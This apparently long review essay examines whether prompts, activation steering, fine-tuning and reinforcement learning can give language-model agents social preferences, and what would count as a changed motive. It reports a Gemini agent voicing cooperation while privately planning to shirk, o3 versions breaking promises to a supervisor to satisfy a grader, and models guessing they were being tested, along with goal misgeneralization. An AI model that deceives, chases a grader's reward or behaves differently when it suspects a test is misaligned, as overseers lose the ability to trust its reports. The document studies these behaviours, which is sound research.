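Port of Mars is a game in which five members of a Mars settlement must maintain shared equipment while competing for points. If the equipment fails, the game ends and everyone loses. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025), Slumbers, Leibo and Janssen had copies of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash play nine rounds. Each player's prompt included an explanation of SVO and an assigned angle of −15, 0, 15, 30 or 60 degrees.

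The player at −15 degrees spent about 3 blocks of time per round on maintenance and finished with 10 points on average, while the player at 60 degrees spent about 7 blocks and finished with 4 points. Some cards gave a player points but damaged the equipment. The player at −15 degrees used 60% of those it could, compared with 20% for the player at 60 degrees. Settlements tended to fail when the players with high angles did less maintenance, so the competitive players depended on the others' work.

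The −15-degree player also sounded more cooperative than its SVO description would suggest. As leader, it told the group, "We can't focus solely on our individual goals", while privately planning to contribute very little. Someone who judged these agents by their messages would have badly misjudged their settings. Settlements survived less often when a prosocial player led, perhaps because such a player was already doing nearly all it could, while a selfish leader could get more work out of the others.

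About 81% of the settlements survived, more than in recent experiments with people. Slumbers and colleagues suggest that the model may have a cooperative tendency that the prompts couldn't fully override, or that regular meetings helped. Without meetings, survival fell to 71%.

They had no human SVO data for this game, but they could compare agents with people from four cultural groups. The agent groups ranked in the same order as the human groups in their use of damaging cards. The two agent groups that valued community spent about twice as much on maintenance as the two that valued individual achievement, whereas the human groups did not differ significantly. The prompts seem to have produced exaggerated versions of the people they described.

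None of these studies shows that a prompt can set a particular weight. To show this, researchers would have to estimate the weight from a model's choices and compare it with the intended one. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) does this with 24 prompts that combine different priorities for one's own payoff, others' payoffs, equality and the environment.

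### When the setting works backwards

A prompt can even have the opposite of its intended effect. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) told models either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish" and had two copies of the same model play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. Each player received a penalty of 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one cooperated, the cooperator received a penalty of 10 and the defector received none. The researchers multiplied all the penalties by factors from 0.01 to 1,000, which doesn't affect which move is better.

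The table shows how much more the models cooperated, in percentage points, when told to be cooperative than when told to be selfish. A negative number means they cooperated more when told to be selfish.

| Model | No penalty above 1 | Larger penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −22 | +21 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | −46 | +22 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −14 | +2 |
| Grok 4.20 | −44 | −30 |
| Qwen3 235B | −91 | −68 |

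Han and colleagues did not establish the cause. The models may sometimes have treated the penalties as points to be won. The numbers would still form a prisoner's dilemma, but with the two moves swapped. A selfish player would choose the move that the researchers count as cooperation, since it would earn 10 points instead of 6, or 2 instead of 0, depending on the other player's move. A cooperative player would choose the other move. In that case, the prompt would have given the model the intended aim, but the model would have misread the payoffs when acting on it.

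The Chinese and Arabic versions encouraged this mistake by telling the models to maximise a reward. But they were only two of the five languages, so they could account for at most 40 of Qwen's 68 points. Rerunning the experiment with gains instead of penalties would be a simple test of the explanation. Until then, the results are a good reason to check that a model understands a game before drawing conclusions about its preferences.

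### Models without a role

A prompt adds to the tendencies a model already has. *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (Li, Jia and Zhao, 2025) compared these tendencies in simulated cities of 225 agents. Each city had nine neighbourhoods, each with room for 50 agents. An agent's satisfaction peaked at 1 when its neighbourhood was half full, and crowding reduced it less than emptiness did.

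This creates a conflict of interest. Suppose an agent moves from a neighbourhood with 20 residents to one with 30. Its own satisfaction rises from 0.80 to 0.88. The 19 agents it leaves behind lose 0.04 each and its 30 new neighbours lose 0.02 each, for a total loss of 1.36.

The agents had no assigned personality, but the researchers told them to consider both their own satisfaction and the city's total. OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini reached about 86% of the best possible total, and almost none of their moves helped the city without also benefiting the agent that moved. Gemini-2.5-Pro and two DeepSeek models reached 100%. Moves that helped the city but left the mover no better off, or worse off, made up 54% of Gemini's moves and 31% and 52% of the DeepSeek models'.

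Li and colleagues call the second group "Altruistic Optimizers". They call the first group, which also includes the small Qwen2.5-7B, "Adaptive Egoists", because a public message board was supposed to make these models more altruistic. The board did raise o1-mini's total from 86% to 93% of the maximum, but o3-mini's total hardly changed, and o3-mini still made no altruistic moves. The percentages may also be based on very few moves, since Gemini's figures would fit a total of 13 moves.

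The larger problem is that the best outcome for the city is also the best for every agent in it. With 25 agents in each neighbourhood, every agent has a satisfaction of 1. An agent that accepts a worse place for a while may be giving something up for the others, or it may have worked out that the city will even out and leave it better off too, so the "altruists" could just be better planners. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to test the models in a city where the highest total satisfaction leaves some agents permanently worse off, and see which models still volunteer to move.

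## Can the disposition be changed inside a language model?

A prompt affects a language model only while it is in the model's context, whereas activation steering and fine-tuning act on the model itself. Steering requires access to the model's internals, so most of the experiments use small open models that are now old.

### Steering step by step

Ma (2026), in *Computational Basis of Large Language Models' Decision Making in Social Simulation*, explains how Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, processes a prompt. The model splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a list of 4,096 numbers. The lists pass through 32 layers. Each layer adds its results to the lists instead of replacing them, so a change made at one layer largely survives in the next. After the last layer, the model converts the final list into a probability for every possible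 next token.

Steering takes advantage of this in three steps:

1. Run the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "generous" and "selfish", and record its internal activity (the list of numbers) at a chosen layer.
2. Subtract one list from the other. The difference is a vector that points from "selfish" towards "generous".
3. Run the model on a new prompt that contains neither word, and add a multiple of the vector at the same layer.

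steered activity = activity + α × (activity for "generous" − activity for "selfish")

When the setting α is 0, the model is unchanged, and a negative α pushes it towards "selfish". Unlike a word in a prompt, α can take any value, although large values make the model's output incoherent.

Two prompts often differ in more ways than the researcher intended. Ma therefore ran 1,000 dictator games, randomly varying the dictator's gender and age, the wording of the game and the chance of meeting the recipient. Ma averaged over many games to get a vector for each factor, then removed whatever that vector shared with the others. Finally, Ma kept only the part of each vector that lay along a "decision vector", the difference between games where the model gave half and games where it gave nothing. Adding the resulting vectors while the model ran substantially changed how the factors related to its gifts.

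After the last step, the remaining vectors for gender and age at any one layer both lie along the decision vector, so they must point in the same direction or in opposite ones. Adding either one pushes the model towards giving half or giving nothing. Ma's method can therefore measure how much gender matters to the decision, but the final intervention contains nothing specific to gender. The model worked out both players' final amounts correctly in only 571 of the 1,000 trials.

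### Which features carry the difference?

A steering vector mixes many things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that helps separate them. It learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and represents the model's activity at each moment as a sum of a few of them. Many features have a recognisable meaning. For example, one feature discussed below makes the model more likely to write "split" or "50".

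Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, used this tool on the version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to follow instructions. They asked the model to divide \$100 and calculated its average gift from the probabilities of its possible answers. With no persona it gave 46.4%, far more than the 28% that people give on average. It gave 49.1% when prompted to be "a generous decision maker" and 22.1% when prompted to be "a selfish decision maker". The generous persona barely changed the gift, so the contrast between the two personas is mostly between the model's ordinary behaviour and a selfish role.

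The researchers then looked for features that lined up with the difference in activity between the two personas. They used nine pairs of prompts with different sums and wordings, and kept only features that appeared in every pair and always pointed in the same direction. They studied the strongest 2,048 of roughly 8.4 million features, and most of those 2,048 were in the middle layers.

A feature can differ between two prompts without affecting the answer, so the researchers used activation patching to test whether selected features affected it. They ran the model on the generous prompt but replaced the values of those features with their values from the selfish prompt. If the features influence the gift, the model should give less.

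They first sorted the features by the kind of question that activated them in other tests. They called 327 features "System 1" because these were relatively more active on questions about sentiment, stereotypes and common misconceptions. Another 328, the "System 2" features, were relatively more active on school mathematics, logic and other questions that take several steps. Patching the System 2 group lowered the average gift by 10.3 percentage points, about 38% of the gap between the two personas. Patching the System 1 group lowered it by 1.0 point, and patching an equally large random set of the unclassified features lowered it by 0.6.

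Zhang and colleagues warn that the labels don't imply humanlike thinking, so the result doesn't show that the model reasons its way to generosity. Patching the features may instead change the answer directly, without changing anything one could call a preference. The model had to answer with a number, and mathematics questions probably activate features that deal with numbers. One System 2 feature promotes "zero" and "0", and another promotes "split" and "50".

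The researchers next built a steering vector from the System 1 and System 2 features and applied it to prompts without a persona. The vector also affected choices in games that weren't used to build it. In a trust game where the amount sent was tripled, the model played first and sent 16.4% of its \$100 without steering, 43.2% with α at 1 and 2.8% with α at −1. Contributions to a public good and offers in the ultimatum game changed in the same directions. The vector had almost no effect on three reasoning puzzles that also require a number as the answer, so it doesn't simply disrupt the model's numerical answers.

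But the puzzles don't rule out a vector that just favours larger numbers. Their correct answers are 1, 5 and 7, whereas in the games the generous answer was always the larger number. A vector that favoured "50" over "0" could change the model's choices in the games without affecting its puzzle answers. In the ultimatum game, steering towards generosity raised the smallest offer the model would accept as the second player, although a player who cared more about the proposer's gain should accept less. The higher demand fits a preference for equal splits, but it also fits a pull towards larger numbers. Asking the model how much it would keep, rather than give, would help to separate the two explanations.

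The vector also came from persona prompts. The experiment shows what the words "generous" and "selfish" do inside the model, and that a researcher can produce much the same effect without using them. The same features may not be responsible for the 46.4% the model gives when it has no persona.

### A direction built from moral dilemmas

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, avoided taking their vector from a game. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 50 moral dilemmas about matters such as charity and helping coworkers. Qwen 2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, answered each one under five instructions to be altruistic and five to be the opposite. Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, rated the answers for altruism, and the researchers kept the pairs in which the two answers clearly differed. The average difference in activity at layer 20 became the vector. (It too depends on instructions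 to play a part, but the instructions had nothing to do with dividing money.)

In the dictator game, Qwen gave \$15 of \$100 without steering and \$55 with the steering vector multiplied by 3. The multiplier is not a weight on the other player's payoff, because a player using such a weight would give nothing if it were below 1 and everything if it were above 1.

Negative steering was much less effective. It made the model slightly more selfish down to a multiplier of −2, but beyond that, gifts in the dictator game and offers in the ultimatum game rose again. Sun and Zhang suggest that selfishness may not be the opposite of altruism inside the model, so steering away from altruism doesn't lead to selfishness. Some of the reversal may also be malfunction, because the model's answers deteriorated at extreme settings, where it sometimes switched between English and Chinese. A model that already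 keeps \$85 has little room to become more selfish. Llama, which started close to an even split, instead had little room to become more generous.

The model's stated reasons changed along with its gifts. With a multiplier of −3, the word "utility" appeared 1.5 times in an average dictator-game answer. With a multiplier of 3, it almost never appeared, and "kind" appeared 1.1 times. But the reasons sometimes changed more than the choices did. In one game, the model decided how much to repay another player after causing them to lose \$100. Raising the multiplier from 0 to 5 tripled the altruism ratings of its answers but increased the payment by only half.

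A second vector, for forgiveness, produced an even larger gap between the model's words and its actions. In trust games where the other player had previously betrayed the model, steering towards forgiveness made its answers sound more forgiving, yet it sent less money. It wrote about rebuilding confidence with a small, careful first step of about \$30. Sun and Zhang's method may partly explain this gap. They built the vectors by averaging activity over the words of written answers, which they chose based on how altruistic or forgiving another model rated them. A vector built this way probably captures how a forgiving person talks as well as how one acts.

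Sun and Zhang also made a vector for what the model expects of others, using prompts about whether other agents would be altruistic. This vector had a larger effect than the original altruism vector on the model's predictions of what another player would give. In people, expectations of others may explain much of the link between SVO and cooperation, and researchers can't easily change either SVO or expectations alone. In a model, it may be possible to adjust them separately.

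*MetaSteer* (2026) also steers models in the dictator and ultimatum games, with separate proself, antisocial and prosocial targets. It reports that methods that steer a model's text better also tend to give more control over its actions. This tendency can hold even if text and action sometimes move in opposite directions, as in Sun and Zhang's forgiveness games.

### Prompts and vectors side by side

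Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) compared prompting and steering directly in *Sparks of Rationality*, although they varied emotions instead of social preferences. They either described an emotion in the prompt or steered the model by adding a vector for that emotion. Their main model was Qwen3-4B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers.

Sadness increased giving in the dictator game, as it does in some studies of people. The prompts and the vectors differed more in a task about how much assistance to give people on welfare. People tend to allocate less when angry and more when sad. The prompts had no consistent effect, while the vectors increased assistance for both emotions, which matches the human pattern for sadness but not for anger.

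Prompts and vectors differed most clearly in gambles. When the prompt described even mild fear, the model never gambled, however good the odds. With the fear vector, it was more cautious but still gambled more often when the expected gain was larger. Across the tasks, prompts usually shifted the model's behavior in the same direction as people's, but often much too far. The vectors' effects were smaller and easier to adjust, but less reliable. Nobody has shown that social preferences behave like emotions here. If they do, a designer who wants a moderately prosocial agent might get an extreme one from a prompt and an unpredictable one from a vector.

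The written reasoning also differed. With a prompt, it was a calm description of what a frightened person would do, which the model then did, whereas with a vector the reasoning itself sounded frightened.

Tak and colleagues also found that models often failed basic tests of consistent preferences when they answered without reasoning first. This is a reason for caution about Zhang and colleagues' results, because their model had to reply with only a number.

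### Training on worked examples

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so it doesn't need a vector or a persona at the time of use. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to act as one of two agents. One maximises its own payoff, and the other follows the homo moralis formula with κ at 0.5, giving equal weight to its own payoff and to what it would get if both players acted alike. For each agent, they wrote 400 examples of prisoner's dilemmas in which the players move in turn. Each example gave the payoffs, worked through the calculation and ended with the agent's best moves.

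They then tested the models on six prisoner's dilemmas, six trust games and six ultimatum games. The table shows average choices for each type of game.

| Choice | Original GPT-4o | Trained to be selfish | Trained as homo moralis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates as first player | 97% | 100% | 98% |
| Cooperates after cooperation | 98% | 0% | 89% |
| Cooperates after defection | 2% | 0% | 6% |
| Returns money in the trust game | 95% | 55% | 88% |
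| Accepts an unequal split in the ultimatum game | 92% | 56% | 49% |

The selfish agent learned never to cooperate as second player, which maximizes its own points. As first player it always cooperated, even when its own stated predictions favored defecting. In one game, mutual cooperation gave each player 45 points and mutual defection gave each 15, while a lone defector got 90 and a lone cooperator 10. The agent predicted that about half of players would cooperate in response to cooperation, and nearly as many in response to defection. By those predictions, it would earn an average of about 28 points by cooperating and about 50 by defecting. Lu and colleagues suspect that cooperation was the best first move in too many of the training examples.

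The agent's selfishness carried over poorly to the other games. In the trust game, the second player earns more by keeping the money, just as a second player in the prisoner's dilemma earns more by defecting on a cooperator. Yet the agent returned money 55% of the time. In the most unequal ultimatum game, it could accept 15 points or reject them and get 10. The selfish choice was to accept, which the original GPT-4o did 54% of the time and the trained agent never did.

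Lu and colleagues also fitted a formula with envy, guilt and κ to each agent's choices. For the homo moralis agent, κ rose from 0.05 in the original model to 0.41, close to the target of 0.5. But its guilt was 0.44, although the training examples were based on zero guilt. The selfish agent had a guilt of 0.22 and a κ of 0.17, when both should have been zero.

Two further tests went beyond such games. In the first, the models said how likely they would be to buy a self-driving car that sacrifices its passengers to save a larger number of pedestrians. The selfish agent answered 87.5 out of 100 when it was riding with a coworker, but 20 when it was riding with a family member. The homo moralis agent answered about 66 in both cases. These answers seem to fit the agents' labels. However, the selfish agent's answers about a car that always protects its passengers are strange for an agent that cares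 only about itself. It put its chance of buying that car at 0 out of 100 with a family member and about 1 out of 100 with a coworker.

In the second test, two agents set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. The competitive price was 1.47, and a monopolist would have charged 1.93. Homo moralis agents generally set lower prices than selfish ones, and often went below 1.47 when the prompt encouraged competition. Lu and colleagues suggest that moral preferences may make AI pricing more competitive.

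The formula predicts the opposite. A seller who asks what would happen if both sellers charged the same price has a reason to raise that price, because customers don't appear in the formula. With κ at 0.5, both sellers would charge about 1.71 in a single round. The low prices may be good for customers, but the agents didn't set them by applying the preference they were supposed to have learned. The experiment also had only three runs for each pair of agents and each prompt.

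Before fine-tuning, Lu and colleagues tried describing the two preferences in a prompt. Both descriptions produced high cooperation that varied little with the payoffs. Fine-tuning clearly had a larger effect, but the comparison favoured it because the prompts contained a general description, while the fine-tuned models had learned from 400 worked calculations.

OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, which the company optimised for science, mathematics and coding, almost never cooperated in the same games and nearly always accepted unequal splits. They had no training on preferences, yet they came closer to pure self-interest than the model Lu and colleagues had trained to be self-interested.

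### Training on moral rewards

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) let a model find the right answers through reinforcement learning, much as researchers train agents in Cleanup, whereas Lu and colleagues showed their model the answers. Their model, Google's very small Gemma2-2b, played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, mainly against tit-for-tat, a strategy that copies the other player's last move. The prompt called the moves "action1" and "action2" so that the model couldn't simply recall what it had read about cooperation.

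The researchers compared four rewards:

| Reward | What the model received | What it learned |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Its own points | To defect |
| Utilitarian | Both players' points added together | To cooperate |
| Deontological | A penalty of 3 for defecting on a player who had just cooperated | Almost never to defect on a cooperator |
| Selfish plus deontological | Its own points, minus the same penalty | To defect about half the time, but not on cooperators |

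The utilitarian reward is equivalent to giving the other player's payoff a weight of 1. The deontological reward (based on duties and rules) doesn't use the other player's payoff at all, so it is easier to apply when nobody knows what others receive. Every prompt asked the model for the move that would earn it the highest score, so the model learned from the moral rewards to act against the apparent instruction.

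Tennant and colleagues also trained some models on the selfish reward for 500 rounds, then on a moral one for another 500. In later tests, these models played much like those trained only on moral rewards. Moral training could therefore reverse a selfish habit, at least in this game.

The researchers then renamed the moves "action3" and "action4" and tried four other games. The deontological models almost always kept to their rule. The utilitarian models cooperated nearly all the time, even in a game where that was a mistake. In that game, each player got 4 if both chose the move that had meant defection in training, and only 1 if both chose the other. A model that had learned to increase the total would have switched, so these models had learned to choose a particular move instead.

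The trained models had apparently learned to choose moves partly by their names and their places in the table. When Tennant and colleagues swapped the meanings of "action1" and "action2", the selfish model began to look moral, and the models trained on moral rewards looked less so. Reversing both the rows and the columns of the payoff table had a similar effect, even with the new names. With other changes to the order, the models mostly played as before. They also did well when the prompt described the payoffs in sentences. But when the prompt offered a choice between cleaning the house with a flatmate and waiting for the flatmate to do it, their answers were closer to random and leaned only slightly in the direction of their training.

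*MoralReason* (2025) objects that Tennant and colleagues tested their models on games too similar to the training game to show that the moral framework had generalised. The utilitarian models' mistake supports this objection, because those models failed the tests that most clearly distinguished pursuing the goal from repeating the trained move. A larger model might do better. Gemma2-2b is so small that it could rarely produce a valid move before training, so Tennant and colleagues also couldn't compare moral rewards with moral prompts.

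One response is to reward the reasoning as well as the result. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) keeps the points from the prisoner's dilemma but replaces the reward for moral actions with a score for the model's written moral reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores the reasoning partly on whether it follows a consistent set of duties and whether it supports the chosen move. The second criterion matters because Sun and Zhang's model so easily came to sound more forgiving while sending less money. But the researchers haven't checked Claude's scores against human moral judgments, so the model may just be learning to write moral reasoning that Claude scores highly.

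## What would show that a motive has changed, and not only behaviour?

If a model learns to write whatever moral reasoning its grader scores highly, its behaviour has changed. Whether its motive has changed too depends partly on what a motive is. There are at least three accounts of motive, and an agent's motive can change under one but not the others.

### Three accounts of a motive

Economists mostly treat a motive as a pattern in choices. They define a person's preference as the ranking of outcomes that her choices reveal, and require only that those choices be consistent. In 2002, James Andreoni and John Miller tested whether choices about giving meet this requirement, using a series of dictator games in which the price of giving varied. A dollar given up might bring the other person two dollars in one game and fifty cents in another. Nearly everyone's choices fitted a single ranking,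 though the rankings differed from person to person.

Suppose someone twice divides 60 tokens between herself and another person. The first time, a token is worth \$1 if she keeps it and \$2 if she gives it away, and she keeps \$50 and gives \$20. The second time the values are reversed, and she keeps \$20 and gives \$50. She gives more when giving is more expensive. Each time, she could have chosen the other split and had tokens left over. Unless she minds either of them getting more money, no single preference explains both choices.

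On this account, an agent can count as having a new motive without registering what its tokens are worth, because all that matters is that its choices have shifted to a consistent and more generous pattern. An agent that always gives away half its tokens passes this test perfectly, since it makes the same choices as someone who wants the product of the two amounts to be as large as possible.

A second account says that a motive requires an internal state that responds to how others are doing and causes the agent's choices. In a neural network, this would be a pattern of activity that tracks the others' welfare and affects what the agent does. The agent that always gives half has no such state, and neither does an apple-picker that only avoids apples hanging alone.

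The third account separates ultimate aims from means. An employee who helps a colleague only to get a good reference pays close attention to the colleague's welfare, but her ultimate aim is the reference. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to identify what an action is for. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome would make some other action just as good. Alice would stop watering her plants if they were certain to grow anyway, so she waters them to make them grow.

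This definition also counts means as intended. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, since it would skip that step if the beans were already there. To find the ultimate aim, a researcher has to follow the chain of means and ends further, for example by guaranteeing the coffee and seeing whether the robot still gets the beans. On the third account, an agent has a social motive only if the chain ends with the others' welfare.

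### Is the added reward the agent's motive?

It is tempting to think that a reinforcement learner's motive is known because the designer wrote it into the reward. The argument has three premises:

1. The designer adds a term to the reward that rises when others do better.
2. Training produces a policy that maximises the reward.
3. A policy that maximises something has that thing as its aim.

The conclusion is that the agent aims at others doing better.

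The first premise is true of reward mixing but less true of inequity aversion, where the reward also rises if a leading agent simply loses some of its lead. The second premise is an idealisation. Turner (2022) points out in *Reward is not the optimization target* that the theorems guaranteeing an optimal policy rely on conditions that real training doesn't meet, such as exploring even disastrous actions.

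Turner objects mainly to the third premise. During training, reward strengthens the computations in a policy that led to the reward, and the policy need not represent the reward at all. Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is processing rubbish and bins at the time, so training strengthens computations about those. The robot may later learn what the button does and still have no reason to press it.

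Training selects as strongly for seeking anything that always accompanies reward as for seeking reward itself. If the goal is the only red object around, an agent that seeks red objects does as well as one that seeks reward. Similarly, evolution selected for reproductive success, but people want many other things.

Turner limits the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly instead of learning a model of the world to plan with. Hughes and colleagues trained their Cleanup agents with such a method. The argument may not apply to many other methods. According to a forum question, *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern has argued that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. The third premise is more likely to hold for an agent that chooses each action by predicting how much reward it will bring.

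Even an agent that aims at its reward needn't have a social motive. It treats the others' apples as a means to that reward. If a fault in the program raised its reward while the others starved, it would still achieve its aim. On the third account, the designer's reward produces a social motive only if the policy comes to aim at the others' gains, which the reward measured, and not at the reward itself.

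### Learning the wrong goal

Training can also produce a policy that aims at neither. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which it avoids obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran skilfully to the end and usually ignored the coin. Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

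In another of their games, the agent got a reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training. When the researchers made them plentiful, the agent routinely collected every key before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. It had learned to pursue keys as a goal, not just as a means of opening chests.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) defines this kind of failure by two conditions. The agent must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation, and its behaviour must fit a different goal. The first condition rules out agents that fail only because they lack the ability to succeed.

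The same thing could easily happen to a social preference. In Cleanup, removing waste nearly always helps the others, so "remove waste" earns much the same reward as "help the others". Removing waste is also easier to learn, because the waste disappears at once and the apples come later. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to pick up such substitutes, which are simpler than the intended goal or give more frequent feedback.

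### When policies do track the reward

Some language models learn to track what earns reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of reinforcement learning, without safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents described an automatic grader that rewarded finishing the task by any means, and company leaders who demanded honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences.

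Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could complete its coding task only by using it. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The documents give the grader and the leaders opposing preferences because a model that wanted to please its developers might otherwise have taken the grader's preference as evidence of what the developers wanted.

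This result is compatible with Turner's argument, which shows only that a policy need not represent reward. Language models are trained on text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning can strengthen computations about them that already exist. Turner had not analysed that case. Højmark and colleagues studied only one training run, and they note that their measure can't distinguish a model that pursues the grader's approval for its own sake from one that pursues it as a means to something else. Still, a model rewarded for cooperating might learn to cooperate only where it expects a grader to reward it.

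### Is a steady role enough?

It is also unclear whose motive a prompt or fine-tuning would change in a language model. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a model as a simulator that produces characters to fit the text so far. In this account, the characters can appear to have goals, but the simulator has none.

"Role play with large language models" uses the game of twenty questions as an analogy. A chatbot that has supposedly thought of an object answers the questions and finally names an object that fits all its answers. But if the user regenerates the last answer, the chatbot may name a different object, because no object was ever fixed. Similarly, when a model plays a generous character, there may be no fixed amount that the character would give up.

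The philosopher David Chalmers disagrees. The post *Role-playing vs Self-modelling* quotes him as saying that Claude, Anthropic's model, "doesn't role-play the assistant, it realizes the assistant". In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he describes the systems people talk to as quasi-agents with quasi-desires. Berger and Dung (2026) explain in *Mask or Mind* that a system has a quasi-desire if its behaviour can be interpreted as desiring something, which roughly means that attributing the desire helps explain and predict what the system does. A model that consistently plays a prosocial character would meet this definition, and playing the character consistently is also all that a prosocial disposition requires.

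The interpretability researcher Jack Lindsey replied to Chalmers that a model will also write John F. Kennedy's lines in a transcript, and that it seems odd to say the model realises Kennedy. The example suggests that, in practice, some roles are more firmly established than others. A character that exists only because of a line in the prompt disappears when that line is removed, while the assistant that developers have trained comes back by default. A firmly established role satisfies the first account of a motive, but the other two accounts also require something of the process that produces the role.

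For someone affected by the agent, the first account may be enough. Shanahan and colleagues concede that once role-play has real effects, for example through email, the distinction between playing an agent and being one "starts to look a little moot". The distinction matters again when someone has to predict what the system will do in a new situation. Berger and Dung warn that observers will find it hard to tell the two apart from behaviour, because playing a character means acting much as the character would, and because role-play theories are often vague about what they predict.

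### Does a motive need a stake?

Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) argue in *Same Method, Different Task* that language models lack something more basic, a stake in what happens. Nothing that happens in a text is good or bad for a system trained to predict it. Cooperation is a problem only for parties that could do better for themselves by acting against the group, and a system can describe such a party without being one.

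If they are right, it is doubtful that SVO applies to these models. A model loses nothing by telling an experimenter it would give away \$50. Unless some outcome of its own matters to it, it has nothing to weigh against the other person's outcome.

Downes and colleagues distinguish three things people might mean by a stake. The first is lasting consequences, so that a loss now limits what the agent can do later. A program can supply these by keeping a running balance. The second is an objective the agent pursues, which a model with fixed weights could have. The third is learning from the results of one's own actions, which requires training. They believe prediction leaves this third kind out.

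In a pilot study, 540 agents built on three models drew supplies from a shared stock for eight periods in groups of four. Some agents had a reserve of 50 units, lost 20 each period, and were removed if the reserve ran out. They needed to take about 13.75 units a period to survive, yet between 22% and 32% of them, depending on the model, ran out. The researchers later asked the agents how much they would take for each amount the others might take. No agent in any condition planned to take the maximum whatever the others took. The researchers suggest that the agents were following a cooperative script even when this meant they would not survive.

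The program granted every request in full, and no agent's requests affected the others. As Downes and colleagues acknowledge, the game therefore contained no social dilemma. Agents had no opportunity to free-ride, so the absence of free-riders means little. Two of the three models also moved their stated plans towards the amount they needed to survive, so a running balance did have some influence.

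The argument is stronger for trade-offs between one's own interests and others' than for concern about others. A bystander with nothing to lose can still want others to do well, but only someone with interests of their own can show how much they would sacrifice. Learning from results isn't enough for a social motive either, since the selfish agents in Cleanup also learned from results.

### Six tests

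The three accounts suggest six ways to test an agent after someone has changed its setting.

Rewording changes the language, the order of the options or the names of the moves, but leaves the outcomes alone. This test suits the first account, since choices that depend on the wording don't reveal a preference over outcomes. For example, some models' scores changed when Saponara and colleagues reversed the slider's options. An agent that ignores both the wording and the outcomes, like the one that always gives half its tokens, can pass without any concern for others.

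Changing prices means varying how much the agent gives up to help and how much good its help does. Moderate changes test the first account, as in Andreoni and Miller's experiment. The extreme case, in which the others get the benefit whatever the agent does, tests the third. An agent that helped only for their sake should then stop helping.

However, an agent may stop for unrelated reasons. In one example from Ward and colleagues, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. The extra sentence probably drew attention to the danger, though a naive reading would be that GPT-4 had wanted the user to learn how to make the explosive. An agent may also continue even when the guaranteed outcome was one of its reasons. Someone who gives to charity to help people, look good and save tax may keep giving when one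 of these benefits is guaranteed anyway, because she still has the other two reasons.

New games show whether an agent has learned more than a particular move. For the first account, they test whether the pattern is general. For the second, they make it less likely that a simple rule explains everything. But a new game is useful only if pursuing the supposed aim requires something other than the familiar action. CoinRun generates its levels automatically, so the agent trained on many different ones, yet the problem appeared only when the coin was moved. Even in a useful new game, an agent can pass if it has learned a separate rule for each kind of game.

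Removing the prompt or the reward tests for a motive in the second account's sense, because a motive inside the agent should outlast the instruction or incentive that produced it. This is a demanding test for a prompted model if the researcher also clears the conversation, since earlier generous moves in it might act as a new prompt. For a reinforcement learner with a fixed policy, the test shows almost nothing, because the reward no longer affects the policy and any habit will persist. If training continues without the added reward, both habits and motives may fade.

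If an agent helps only when someone is watching, it probably helps to gain approval. Removing the observers therefore tests the third account. An agent that has no representation of observers will pass this test whatever its motive. A more capable agent may pass because it suspects that someone is still watching. Højmark and colleagues saw models reason that a stated conflict between users and a grader was a test, and side with the users because they thought that would score well. This is one reason the researchers changed the models' beliefs through training rather than prompts.

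The most direct test of the second account is to intervene on the agent's internal activity. A researcher finds activity that appears to represent the others' welfare, changes it, and checks whether the agent's choices change as expected. But the activity may represent something else, such as a preference for larger numbers in the answer. Even if it does represent the others' welfare, the agent may be tracking that welfare only because it affects the agent's own reward, so this test can't establish an ultimate aim.

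### Four reasons to clean a river

Suppose an agent in Cleanup regularly leaves the apple field to clean the river. It might clean out of habit whenever it sees waste, because the others then get more apples, so that it can eat more later, or because it dislikes being ahead, which Hughes and colleagues call guilt. In the ordinary game, its behaviour could be the same in all four cases.

The next test puts the agent behind a fence, where it can reach the river but never the apples. The table shows what each agent should do if it understands the situation.

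| Situation | Habit | Own future apples | Dislike of being ahead | Others' benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Others are in the field | Cleans | Stops | Stops | Cleans |
| Nobody is in the field | Cleans | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| Others are in the field, but apples grow however dirty the river is | Cleans | Stops | Stops | Stops |

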